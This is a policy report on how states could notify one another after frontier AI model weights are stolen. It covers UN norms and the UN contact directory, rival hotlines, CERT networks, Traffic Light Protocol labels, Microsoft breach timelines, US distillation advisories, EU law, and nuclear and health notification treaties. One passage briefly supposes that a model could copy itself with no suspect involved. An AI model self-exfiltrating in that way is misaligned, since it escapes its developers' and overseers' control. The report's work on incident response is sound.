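Norm (h) creates a stronger expectation of help than the others, but only for attacks on critical infrastructure. The United Nations commentary gives energy, health care, finance, telecommunications and elections as examples of critical sectors, and doesn't mention AI. However, each state decides for itself what is critical and can add sectors to that list. The United States, which has long treated information technology as a critical sector, could therefore designate OpenAI or Anthropic as critical infrastructure without other states' agreement.

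A theft from a designated developer would fall under norm (h) even if it caused no damage or disruption, because the norm applies to infrastructure "subject to malicious ICT acts". (ICT, short for information and communications technologies, is the UN's usual term for computers and networks.) The United States could ask the Dutch authorities to secure the server, and they should offer whatever help is reasonably available, though under the commentary they wouldn't have to guarantee a result. Designation would add much less under norm (f), which is against states damaging critical infrastructure or impairing its services, because a spy who quietly copies a file does neither.

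Designation wouldn't lead to a warning for anyone else, since the request for help goes only to a state that can provide it. It might even reduce disclosure, because a government that officially regards a company as vital to national security may classify more of what it knows about an attack on the company.

The countries in danger could also use the norm to ask for help. If criminals used the stolen model against Kenyan banks, Kenya could treat the banks as critical infrastructure and ask the United States for assistance, including a description of what the model can do. But Kenya would first have to learn that the attackers were using an American model, and the attacks would already have begun.

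### How a message goes through the UN directory

To follow any of these norms, an official has to know whom to call. Governments agreed in 2022 to set up a global directory of contacts for cyber incidents, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) manages. Under the rules that the United Nations published in 2023, joining is voluntary, and each state can nominate a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. If the United States decided to warn Kenya through the directory, and both countries had nominated contacts, the exchange would go roughly as follows:

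1. An American official logs in to a protected website and looks up the Kenyan contacts. An entry can name an office or an individual, with a telephone number, an email address and working languages.
2. The official decides which contact to use. Diplomats talk to diplomats, mainly to prevent misunderstandings, and technical staff talk to technical staff, who often work at the national CSIRT.
3. The American contact calls or emails, gives a name and affiliation, describes the incident and says how urgent it is.
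4. The two sides agree on a channel for the rest of the conversation, and each names the agency that will handle the incident. The directory itself doesn't carry or store confidential messages.
5. Kenya answers at once, or says that it will look into the matter and estimates when it will reply. It may also decide not to respond.

The UN's suggested procedure is for a state that wants information about an incident, but the rules also allow technical contacts to offer information, as a state would when warning others. The rules don't limit the directory to attacks that interrupt a service, so a government could use it today for stolen AI weights.

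The directory is less convenient for a danger that concerns everyone, because its rules describe conversations between two states and provide no way to send one notice to all participants. The United States could email every contact in the directory, but it would have to agree on a secure channel with each government separately before sharing anything sensitive. That favours a short first message that would do little harm if leaked, perhaps containing the name of the model and the kinds of misuse to prepare for.

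Confidentiality could also delay warnings, because contacts are supposed to pass information to third parties only by mutual consent. Read strictly, this rule would stop Kenya's CSIRT from telling Kenyan banks about the stolen model until the United States agreed. The sender could avoid the delay by stating in the first message what the recipient may pass on and to whom, as response teams do with the Traffic Light Protocol.

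Only governments have access to the directory, so OpenAI couldn't have used it to tell Australia about its models' activity in September 2026. OpenAI would have had to tell the US government, which could then have looked up Australia's contacts if both countries took part.

UNODA's staff have also drafted a sample communication template. According to the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states are ready to develop it further but want it to remain flexible and voluntary, so that it doesn't slow them down in an emergency. They also want technical requests to be factual and objective. The 2021 commentary suggested that such templates list the technical data needed and the nature of the request, but allow states to leave gaps. After a weight breach, a government could add details that NIS2 reports may also lack, such as the model's version and capabilities,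 without waiting for UN agreement.

### Who has joined, and who answers

Participation in the directory grew quickly at first and then slowed. UNODA invited nominations in January 2024, and 92 states had responded when the directory opened on 9 May (Digital Watch, *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*, 2024). By February 2025 it had 116 states and nearly 300 individual contacts (Digital Watch, *Agenda item 5*, 2025). By that October it had passed 120 states, a little over 60% of the UN's 193 members (Digital Watch, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025). Many governments told the UN that poorer states needed help to take part, so the missing countries may well be those with the fewest other ways to receive a warning.

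Every six months, UNODA runs a "ping" test, asking everyone in the directory to confirm receipt within 48 hours. If nobody replies, UNODA tries to reach the government by other means and encourages it to update its contact details. The test catches dead addresses, which are a common problem. A UNIDIR (2023) study of existing directories for disarmament and cyber contacts found that details could be out of date and that only a few of the bodies running the directories carried out such tests.

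Digital Watch reports that a UN official called the December 2024 test successful, but there appears to be no published response rate. The 48-hour limit is so lenient that Services Australia, which took a day to read OpenAI's email, would have passed. A useful test for weight thefts would take place at night or on a weekend and measure how long it took to reach someone who could act.

In March 2025, UNODA and its partners also ran simulation exercises in which officials practised the diplomatic and technical roles. The 2025 final report calls for these exercises to continue regularly. Adding a scenario about a stolen model would take little effort and would quickly show whether cyber contacts could reach the right people in their own health ministries.

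### The 2025 report and the Global Mechanism

States used to discuss cyber security at the UN in temporary groups. The last one ended in July 2025, when they adopted its final report by consensus and agreed to replace the group with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism.

The United Nations report discusses AI mainly as a tool for attackers. It notes that large language models have lowered the barriers to malicious cyber activity, including through AI-written malware. States also "underscored the need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems" and of the data used to train them. That wording is broad enough to include protecting weights, but the report doesn't mention weights or propose that states tell one another about thefts of AI models.

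The report also expresses concern about the growing market in hacking tools, which are easily available to governments and criminals and make attacks harder to defend against. States proposed steps to ensure that trade in these tools complies with international law. A stolen model that is good at finding software flaws raises the same concern, and may be more capable than any tool on sale. States can block a sale by refusing a licence, but they can't block a theft that way, so a warning is one of the few measures left.

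The report leaves room for new norms, and for binding obligations if states want them. The obstacle is getting states to agree. At the Global Mechanism's first session in March 2026, members elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair but did not agree on a provisional agenda or on who would help run the working groups (Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*). In April, Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, questioned whether the forum would lead to cooperation or become another place for geopolitical stalemate.

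The first full debate, in July, was more practical. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Argentina argued that the directory's success would depend less on ping tests than on whether states trusted it enough to use it. Vanuatu welcomed the growing number of channels but pointed out that some governments had to operate all of them at once, often through the same few officials. It wanted clear guidance on what each channel was for, and no duplication of what already worked elsewhere. This is a good argument against creating a separate network for AI incidents, at least for small states, because their officials could easily lack the time to check another inbox.

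At the July session, Russia called for legally binding agreements, an improved directory and cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Two working groups meet on 7–11 December 2026, one on specific security challenges and the other on helping states build their abilities. Either could recommend a template or an exercise for stolen weights, but the full membership would have to approve it by consensus.

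### Channels between rivals

If a foreign intelligence service stole weights, the two governments involved would probably distrust each other. The UN directory includes rival states, but older channels that also include rivals have a longer record.

| Channel | Who can use it | Fit with a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russia links, 2013 | The two governments | Suitable for urgent complaints and questions about an intrusion |
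| US–China hotline, agreed in 2015 | The two governments | Suitable for requests about cybercrime, including theft of trade secrets |
| OSCE contacts | 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, including Russia and the United States | Suitable for consultations about an incident, but excludes China |
| Budapest Convention police contacts | Around 80 states, but not Russia or China | Suitable for preserving evidence on a server |
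| UN cybercrime convention police contacts | States that join the 2024 convention | Similar, and open to Russia and China |

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to let their governments send messages about cyber incidents over the link between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which dated from the Cold War and already had staff on duty around the clock. They also agreed to set up a direct telephone line between senior officials and to have their response teams exchange technical information. The most attractive feature of this arrangement is that it uses existing staff and equipment, so a government could add reports of weight breaches without building a new office.

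The best-known use of the link came on 31 October 2016, when the United States sent Russia a message about interference in the presidential election. The message arrived, but a communications channel can guarantee no more than that. Russia denied interfering, and the publication of stolen emails continued. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in 2019 that his government had offered to publish the correspondence and that Washington had refused. When the two governments disagreed in public about the exchange, nobody else could read the messages to check their accounts.

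Later contacts between the United States and Russia produced results for a time. In January 2022, Russia's security service detained members of the REvil ransomware gang after the United States provided information about them. Three months later, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Russian official said Washington had closed its cyber security channel with Moscow. Rivals can evidently act on each other's information about criminals, but the channel for sharing it may be closed when they need it most.

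In a 2015 agreement, the United States and China each promised not to carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give their companies a commercial advantage. The agreement is unusually relevant to AI models because it covers theft that damages nothing, which most of the UN norms handle poorly. The two governments also promised timely responses to requests for information about malicious activity, and a hotline for problems with those requests. However, the promise on trade secrets leaves out theft for military or intelligence purposes, and a government could easily claim such a purpose for stealing a frontier model. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking its promise. There appears to be no public record of either side using the hotline in a serious incident.

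The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has kept a directory of cyber contacts since its members agreed on their first confidence-building measures in 2013. The directory was one of the models for the UN's, along with those of the Organization of American States and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, according to the Russian think tank PIR Center. It has an advantage over a two-way hotline because the other 55 members can still use it when two members quarrel.

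Police networks are the only channels in the table that rest on a treaty. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires each party to have a contact available at all hours to help preserve data, collect evidence and locate suspects. This channel best fits the case where the only stolen copy is on a rented server abroad, because the police there can order the hosting company to keep the data while prosecutors complete the paperwork. The UN's own cybercrime convention provides for a similar network. Russia and China signed the convention when it opened for signature in October 2025, but the United States did not.

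Police contacts are a poor way to warn everyone else. The Budapest Convention allows a party to send another party information unprompted, but only when this might help with an investigation or lead to a request for cooperation. There is little reason to send a Kenyan detective a description of a model that nobody has yet used in Kenya, and the detective might not know which bank supervisor to forward it to. If a model copied itself, there might be no suspect or obvious crime, so the police could doubt they had a role.

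### Whether voluntary channels produce disclosure

Supporters of voluntary arrangements can argue that governments which would never sign a treaty with each other have accepted the norms and joined the directory. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* notes that the experts who wrote the 2021 commentary reached consensus even though some countries in the group were targets of hostile operations by others, including the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The directory also already exists, whereas a binding agreement on AI thefts would take years to negotiate.

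A voluntary channel is also most useful to countries with few other contacts. The EU made this point about the directory at the Global Mechanism, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. The United States doesn't need the UN to find the right person in London or Tokyo, but it may well need the UN to find one in Nuku'alofa, the capital of Tonga. Tonga's delegate said in July that small states don't have wide networks of diplomats working on cyber matters.

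Tonga's experience also shows the limits of a contact directory. When attackers hit its health system in 2025, Tonga got help quickly through relationships it had built with partners over the previous decade. It later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible. Tonga presented this as an example of confidence-building and strongly supports the directory, but in its account it credits existing partners and doesn't mention using the directory.

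The main objection is that having a channel doesn't give anyone a reason to use it. The norms largely describe what a victim seeking help would do anyway, and a government whose company has had a dangerous model stolen or leaked risks almost nothing under the UN system by staying silent. Nuclear and health agreements at least contain binding duties to notify.

Distrust makes the problem worse. Before the directory existed, PIR Center predicted that contacts between friendly countries would go smoothly but others would stall. The state receiving a message might dispute the facts or ignore it, and the sender might prefer to make a public accusation. Russia's proposal would have sent requests to technical contacts only when there were no tensions between the two states. Under that design, if the governments were on bad terms, the people best able to secure a server would be the last to hear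 about a theft.

Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, argues that technology and rivalry between the great powers have outpaced efforts to agree on norms. The UN's last working group took four years to produce its final report and added no new norms to the 11 from 2015. AI strengthens Meyer's argument, because during those four years AI models went from writing simple code to breaking into other companies' servers.

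Binding rules wouldn't necessarily solve this. Russia has long favoured a cyber treaty, while the United States and many of its allies have resisted one, partly because they fear it would help governments control information. A treaty without the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, would do little about weight breaches. A voluntary norm would be more useful if the United States followed it, even if a dozen other states did not.

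Nobody outside the governments concerned can tell how well the directory works in practice. There appears to be no public case of a state using it to warn others about a real incident, but exchanges are confidential, so successful warnings could have gone unnoticed. States could let outsiders judge the directory without revealing any secrets if, during its six-monthly tests, each government also reported how many messages it had sent and received and how long the replies took.

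## How allied response teams warn one another

Response teams send most warnings through long-standing relationships like those that brought Tonga help in 2025. An analyst who finds an intruder contacts colleagues abroad whom she already trusts, usually without a legal duty to do so. These networks can be faster and more discreet than the UN directory, but their members decide who can join, and several depend heavily on American agencies.

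### Who belongs to which network

The largest network is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990. It has more than 837 member teams from governments, companies and universities in 115 countries (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST announces 2026 cyber security conference trio*). Existing members vouch for new ones, so membership shows that someone has checked a team's identity. Analysts mainly use FIRST, which doesn't run an alarm centre, to find the right person at another team, whom they may already have met at a conference.

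FIRST is too open for sharing secrets with all its members at once. TechNode (2019) listed Google, Apple and the Chinese company Alibaba as members, so a message to the whole membership about a stolen model could reach the developer's competitors.

The European Government CERTs group is much smaller. The Dutch NCSC's *International network* page describes it as an operational group in which government teams informally share technical knowledge about incidents. In *National and International Collaboration*, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, calls it an informal coalition whose members face similar problems. The group includes British, Norwegian and Swiss teams, which are outside the EU's own CSIRTs network. A Dutch analyst can therefore use it to contact the British team without waiting for the EU and the UK to sign an agreement.

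The Five Eyes countries, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have shared intelligence since the 1940s. In all but the United States, the national cyber centre is part of the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The five countries can exchange classified material, including how an intelligence service traced a thief, which a government would leave out of almost any other notice. These ties to intelligence agencies also create a risk, because an agency that routinely breaks into foreign networks is well placed to obtain a stolen model for itself.

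NATO's Cyber Security Centre protects the alliance's own networks. In 2016, CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's institutions, signed a technical agreement with the centre to exchange cybersecurity information, according to CERT-EU's *About us* page. A warning can therefore pass between the EU's institutions and NATO without going through a national government.

Response teams in the Asia-Pacific region have worked together since 2003 through APCERT, which holds an annual drill. Its members include teams from China, Japan and Taiwan, so it gives rivals a working-level contact that the Five Eyes can't offer. A separate Pacific network, PaCSON, has linked Tonga, Vanuatu and other island states with Australia and New Zealand since 2018.

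### From a log entry to a public advisory

In the earlier example, someone uses an engineer's login over a weekend to copy a Californian developer's weights from rented servers in Belgium. The logs might record the time of the login, the internet address used, the files the account read and where it sent them. Investigators turn the useful parts into indicators of compromise, which here might be the address of the receiving server and the name of the fake website that captured the engineer's password. A thief who uses a valid login leaves fewer traces than one who installs malicious software, and can switch to new servers within days.

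Hashes of the stolen files could serve as another indicator. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and the developer can calculate one for each file and ask cloud companies to look for exact matches in their storage. This could help defenders find the stolen copy, while most indicators help them find the intruder. A thief can easily change the hash by encrypting the file or altering a single number in it, but sending the hashes takes almost no effort.

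The developer passes the indicators to the FBI or to CISA, the American cyber agency. An analyst there attaches a Traffic Light Protocol label to the indicators and enters them in a shared platform. Many teams use MISP, free software that an analyst at the Belgian defence ministry started in 2011. Luxembourg's response team, CIRCL, now leads its development.

The analyst records the theft in MISP as an "event", with each indicator as an entry, and chooses whether the event stays on one server, goes to a named group of organisations, or spreads to connected servers and beyond. MISP also compares new entries with old ones. If a Finnish team had recorded the same server address during an attack on a telephone company, both teams would see the match and could compare their findings. Recipients can load the indicators into their monitoring software, which searches their networks automatically.

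All this can take minutes once someone has decided to share. The decision usually takes longer, because the victim may want its lawyers to approve the text first.

The analyst could also add a written description in MISP of which model is missing and what it can do. But monitoring software can't act on a sentence about a model's virology capabilities, so somebody has to read it and call the right ministry. A team that relies on automatic feeds could easily miss it.

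The last stage is often a joint public advisory, in which several agencies describe the attackers' methods and recommend defences. Agreeing on the text with many governments takes time. CISA and the FBI publicly confirmed Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against telecommunications companies, and then issued guidance with a few close allies. Agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory on the campaign in August 2025, more than nine months after the public confirmation. A government that relied only on joint advisories would be among the last to learn of a weight theft.

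### Who may pass a warning on

Response teams had used the Traffic Light Protocol for nearly two decades by early 2023, according to CISA (2023), although FIRST did not formally publish a first version until 2016. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* sets out the current version, from 2022. The table applies this version to a notice about stolen weights.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use after a weight theft |
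|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | Address of the server that holds the copy |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | How the thief got in |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | Which model is missing, what it can do, and most indicators |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Advice on protecting weights from the same method |
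| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public advisory |

TLP:AMBER is probably the most useful of these labels for warning other states. It lets recipients share a notice with clients who need to know, and a national team's clients include its stakeholders and constituents. Kenya's response team could therefore pass an AMBER notice from the United States to Kenyan banks without asking permission. Under the UN directory's rule on mutual consent, it might have to ask first.

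Marking a warning TLP:GREEN could keep it from people who need it if the stolen model is dangerous for reasons unrelated to computers. Recipients may share a GREEN warning only within their community, which they should assume means cybersecurity and defence unless the sender defines it. A response team that followed the rule strictly couldn't forward a GREEN warning about biological weapons to a laboratory that makes DNA to order. The sender can avoid this by naming such laboratories and health ministries as part of the community in the first message.

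No authority enforces the labels. FIRST says the protocol is not a formal classification scheme and is not meant to affect freedom of information laws, so a court could in principle order a government to release a message marked RED. A team that breaks the rules mainly risks losing its colleagues' trust. That risk works well to deter leaks of ordinary indicators, because a team that leaks them will probably stop receiving them. It is a much weaker deterrent when the message contains the location of a frontier model, which a government might value more than years of indicators.

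### Two intrusions at Microsoft

Two well-documented cases show how long these warnings take. In the first, attackers used previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, to break into organisations around the world. In the second, attackers copied a secret key from Microsoft and used it to read other people's email. American and allied governments linked both attacks to China.

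| Stage | Exchange attacks | Stolen signing key |
|---|---|---|
| First known misuse | Early January 2021 | Mid-May 2023 |
| Who noticed | Security firm Volexity, in January | US State Department, on 15 June |
| Microsoft knew of the attacks | By 2 February | 16 June |
| Microsoft warned the public | 2 March | 11 July |
| FBI and CISA joint advisory | 10 March | 12 July |

Volexity noticed the Exchange attacks when two customers' servers began sending out unusual amounts of data. A researcher at the Taiwanese firm DEVCORE had separately reported the main flaw to Microsoft on 5 January. Microsoft had planned to release its fixes on 9 March but brought them forward by a week as the attacks spread. The next day, CISA ordered US federal agencies to act, and response teams in other countries published their own alerts within days.

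This was too late for many victims. In the last days of February, several groups had started breaking into any exposed server they could find. The UK government later said the attacks had affected more than a quarter of a million servers.

Microsoft gave some security companies technical details on 23 February so they could prepare. It later investigated whether one of them had leaked the information to attackers, though nobody has publicly proved that it did. The suspicion alone is a good reason to limit early notices to what recipients need.

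On 19 July, more than four months after the repairs, the United States, the EU, NATO and others jointly criticised China over the attacks. The technical warnings came much sooner because they didn't depend on governments agreeing whom to blame. A notice about stolen weights could likewise go out before anyone identifies the thief.

The 2023 case is closer to a weight theft, since the thieves copied a secret key and Microsoft's services kept running. Microsoft used the key to sign the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. With their copy, the thieves could forge these tokens and open mailboxes without a password. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, later counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

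The State Department caught the thieves because its analysts had written an alert for unusual access to email. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft then offered only to customers with more expensive licences. Victims without the log had little chance of noticing the thieves. Microsoft took about 10 days to work out that the thieves were forging tokens, and by early July its systems no longer accepted the key. The public advisory came 27 days after the first detection.

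In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that the stolen key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It didn't add until March 2024 that it had found no such file containing the key. The review board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the thieves had obtained the key. A government that had forwarded the first explanation would have had to correct it six months later, as with the Fireworks notices.

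A weight theft would be harder to deal with. The State Department could detect the misuse of the key because the thieves used it on a service that kept logs. Microsoft could then cancel the key and notify the customers whose mailboxes the thieves had opened. By the time the public advisory appeared, the stolen key no longer worked. Four weeks after a weight theft, misuse of the weights might only be starting, and nobody would know who the future victims were.

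There appears to be no public account of when Washington privately warned its allies in either case. The dates therefore show how long the public waited, but the other Five Eyes governments may have known much sooner.

### American warnings about distilled models

Two American warnings in 2026 are the closest governments have come to notifying one another about copied AI models. Both concern distillation, not stolen weights, but they show how the US government might warn other states.

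On 24 April, the State Department sent a cable to its diplomatic and consular posts worldwide, telling diplomats to raise "adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models" with their foreign counterparts, Satter (2026) reported for Reuters. The cable named the China-based companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It described distilled models as cheap products that match the originals on some benchmarks but lack their full performance and security protections. A separate message went to Beijing for diplomats to raise with the Chinese government.

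Most recipients would have known the main accusation already. The White House had made it publicly the day before, and OpenAI and Anthropic had accused the same three companies earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The cable's stated purpose was also to warn other states about using distilled models and to "lay the groundwork" for further American outreach.

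A diplomatic cable, though, can reach nearly every government at once, including those outside FIRST, the Five Eyes and the UN directory, and it needs no new agreement. After a weight theft, the State Department could have its embassies deliver a short warning within a day or two. An ambassador's contacts in a foreign ministry may not know what to do with a server address, so the cable would work best alongside a technical notice.

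The NSA, CISA and FBI issued the second warning on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies named in the cable. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and listed many of the models involved. They also described methods such as buying access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hides where a request comes from.

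The agencies labelled the advisory TLP:CLEAR, so anyone could read and forward it. Within two days, WaterISAC, which shares security information with American water utilities, had passed it on in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Water companies have little need to know about distillation, but they would want to hear about a stolen model that could attack their control systems, and a warning sent this way would reach them.

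According to the agencies, the campaigns had been going on since at least late 2024. The cable came about 16 months after that, and the advisory about 20. The agencies don't say when they learned of the campaigns, so they may have taken less time than this to warn others.

Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies allege that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models didn't come out until August and September of that year. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3, so the agencies may have named the right models but given the wrong dates. A foreign analyst would still want a correction before relying on the rest.

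No other country's agencies signed the advisory, although it calls for information-sharing with "allied nations". Its recommendations are for American AI companies, which may be why the agencies didn't seek foreign signatures.

China rejected both warnings. After the cable, its embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry (Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, 2026). In September, a foreign ministry spokesperson told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims,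 vows countermeasures*, 2026).

None of the three companies named in the cable immediately responded to Reuters, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press in September. DeepSeek had said earlier that it trained V3 on data collected from the web and had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI.

Doubts also came from outside the Chinese government. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the American claims about Kimi K3. The September advisory makes a more specific allegation, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train the model. Chen and Li complain in the state-run Global Times that the agencies gave no evidence. That is an exaggeration, since the agencies named models, methods and periods,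 but outsiders can't check the underlying records.

This matters for weight breaches because the United States had a commercial interest in both warnings. Other governments could reasonably suspect that it wanted them to stop buying Chinese models. If the United States later used the same channels and talk of theft to report stolen weights, some of them might dismiss the report as another trade complaint. File hashes would help, because a government that found a suspicious copy could check it against them.

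### Routes out of the EU's networks

A warning may also need to go from Europe to the United States. In the example of the Californian developer with an Irish subsidiary, the Irish authorities might receive a report before American agencies do, or the AI Office might have details that those agencies lack. EU law provides three main routes for such a warning.

The most formal route is Article 17 of NIS2, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 17 International cooperation*. It allows the EU to sign agreements that let other countries or international organisations take part in particular activities of the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe. Under such an agreement, the United States or Britain could hear about a theft of AI weights at the same time as the member states. But the EU's governments must approve the agreement, normally with the Parliament's consent, so it can't be improvised during an emergency.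 The EU appears to have no Article 17 agreement with the United States. ENISA and CISA signed a working arrangement in December 2023, but it covers cooperation between the two agencies and doesn't admit CISA to the networks.

The quickest way to warn a team outside the EU needs no EU agreement. A recital in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* confirms that member states may still cooperate and share information with non-EU countries on their own. Article 10 lets each CSIRT build relations and exchange relevant information with those countries' national teams, using the Traffic Light Protocol. The Irish team could therefore send CISA a TLP:AMBER notice on the day it received the developer's report. It could also send one to Kenya, though it has no duty to send either notice.

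The third route is for information that the AI Office holds. Paragraph 5 of the EU AI Act's *Article 78* lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the country, and the exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for the United States to learn about incidents that its own laws don't oblige companies to report. They accept that setting up the system would cost something but think not doing so would be a missed opportunity.

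The term "regulatory authority" could cause difficulties on the American side. The United States has no federal AI regulator, and CISA mostly advises companies, so a cautious lawyer at the Commission might doubt that CISA qualifies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, isn't a regulator either. Ideally, an arrangement would name the bodies that may receive reports and state that they may share those reports with their own response teams.

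Without an arrangement, the AI Office could still rely on paragraph 4, which preserves existing powers to exchange information and issue warnings. It could probably tell the US government that someone had taken a dangerous model and what to prepare for. Sharing details from the developer's confidential risk report would be harder to justify. The AI Office therefore has a narrower legal route than the CSIRTs for telling other countries, even though it knows more about the model.

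### Dependence on the United States

Trusted networks work best for countries that already belong to them. Britain could learn of the theft of an American model through the Five Eyes, NATO, FIRST or the European government group. A country without a team in any of them would have to wait for a public advisory or a visit from a diplomat. Sharing in these networks is voluntary, so members face no penalty for leaving that country out.

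American law affects even FIRST, the global network of response teams. TechNode reported that FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019 to comply with US export rules, and warned that this could put the company's many users at risk because FIRST members share information about threats. Legal restrictions could exclude a team when its country needs a warning, even if its analysts have good relationships with other teams.

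The dependence is greater for weight breaches, because most frontier developers are American. CISA would often be expected to turn a developer's report into indicators and send them abroad, but it has lost much of its capacity. About a third of its roughly 3,400 staff left during 2025. When the US government shut down that October, the plan was to keep only 889 CISA employees at work. A 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share cyber threat information lapsed the same day, and Congress revived it only temporarily in November.

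Other countries had a warning of what this could mean in April 2025, when the American contract that funds CVE, the catalogue of software flaws that defenders worldwide use, came within a day of running out before CISA extended it. The following month ENISA opened a European vulnerability database, which it had been preparing under NIS2. But Europe can't build a replacement for an American agency's access to an American developer.

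The United States is also taking part in fewer international bodies. In January 2026, President Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 organisations, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, where governments and companies help other countries build their cyber defences. The immediate effect on notification is small because the forum doesn't send incident warnings, but it does help train the kind of teams that would have to receive them.

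American agencies are still cooperating, however. They led the 13-country advisory on Salt Typhoon after many of CISA's staff had left, and Salivio lists CISA among the organisations providing speakers for FIRST's 2026 conferences. The NSA and FBI also have their own foreign partners, so a warning about weights wouldn't have to go through CISA.

Allies may find it harder to learn about the models themselves. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release, and that the US government had temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's most advanced models. If someone stole such a model, British officials might hear about it within hours through the Five Eyes, but their experts would have to rely on American descriptions of what the model could do.

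## How nuclear and health notification work, and how they have performed

Allied response teams warn one another voluntarily, but most governments have accepted a legal duty to warn other countries of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. Both duties are old enough to have a track record, which is mixed. In several of the best-known cases, other countries learned of the danger from their own instruments or from the internet before the responsible government told them much. They would rarely be able to learn of a quiet theft of AI weights in these ways.

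### Who sends what after a nuclear accident

Governments adopted the nuclear treaty in Vienna five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state has to act when an accident under its jurisdiction releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another country's radiological safety. The Convention covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste stores, transport and radioactive sources in hospitals and factories. The notice then travels as follows:

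1. The state "forthwith" tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that the release may physically affect. It can contact those countries itself or go through the IAEA. The first message gives the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location.
2. The IAEA forwards the message to all parties to the Convention, all its own members, any other country at risk and the relevant international organisations.
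3. The state promptly follows up with what it knows about the cause, the likely course of the accident, the size and height of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures. It adds updates as the emergency develops.
4. The IAEA gives these details to any party or member that asks. Recipients can use them freely unless the sender provided them in confidence.

Every party and the IAEA must keep a contact point available at all times. The UN's cyber directory has no equivalent of the second step, in which one message reaches everyone. The third step requires the sender to describe how the danger is likely to develop. An equivalent list of required information for stolen weights would include what the model can do, which the EU doesn't require in its cyber reports.

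The Convention sets no deadline in hours and doesn't define how much radiation counts as significant for another country, so the state that had the accident makes that judgement first. The IAEA can't forward an accident report until a state sends one, and no article lets it demand an answer from a state that stays silent. A party can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other side opted out, but these proceedings would come far too late to serve as a warning.

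Article 3 makes notice voluntary for other nuclear accidents, which in practice means those involving nuclear weapons. The five main nuclear powers said at the time that they would report these anyway. Negotiators of an agreement on AI weights would probably face a similar demand to exempt military models.

### Who sends what after an outbreak

The current International Health Regulations date from 2005 and bind 196 countries (World Health Organization (WHO), *International Health Regulations*). Each country names a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. National authorities must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A country can therefore notify WHO three days after its national authorities first hear of an outbreak and still meet the deadline.

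Officials decide whether to notify by using a flow chart in an annex to WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. Four diseases skip most of the chart: smallpox, polio from wild-type virus, influenza of a new subtype and SARS. A single case of any of them is notifiable, even if the patient recovers and infects nobody. For everything else, officials ask four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
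- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers require a notice. Under the annex, an event can count as serious even if few or no people have fallen ill yet.

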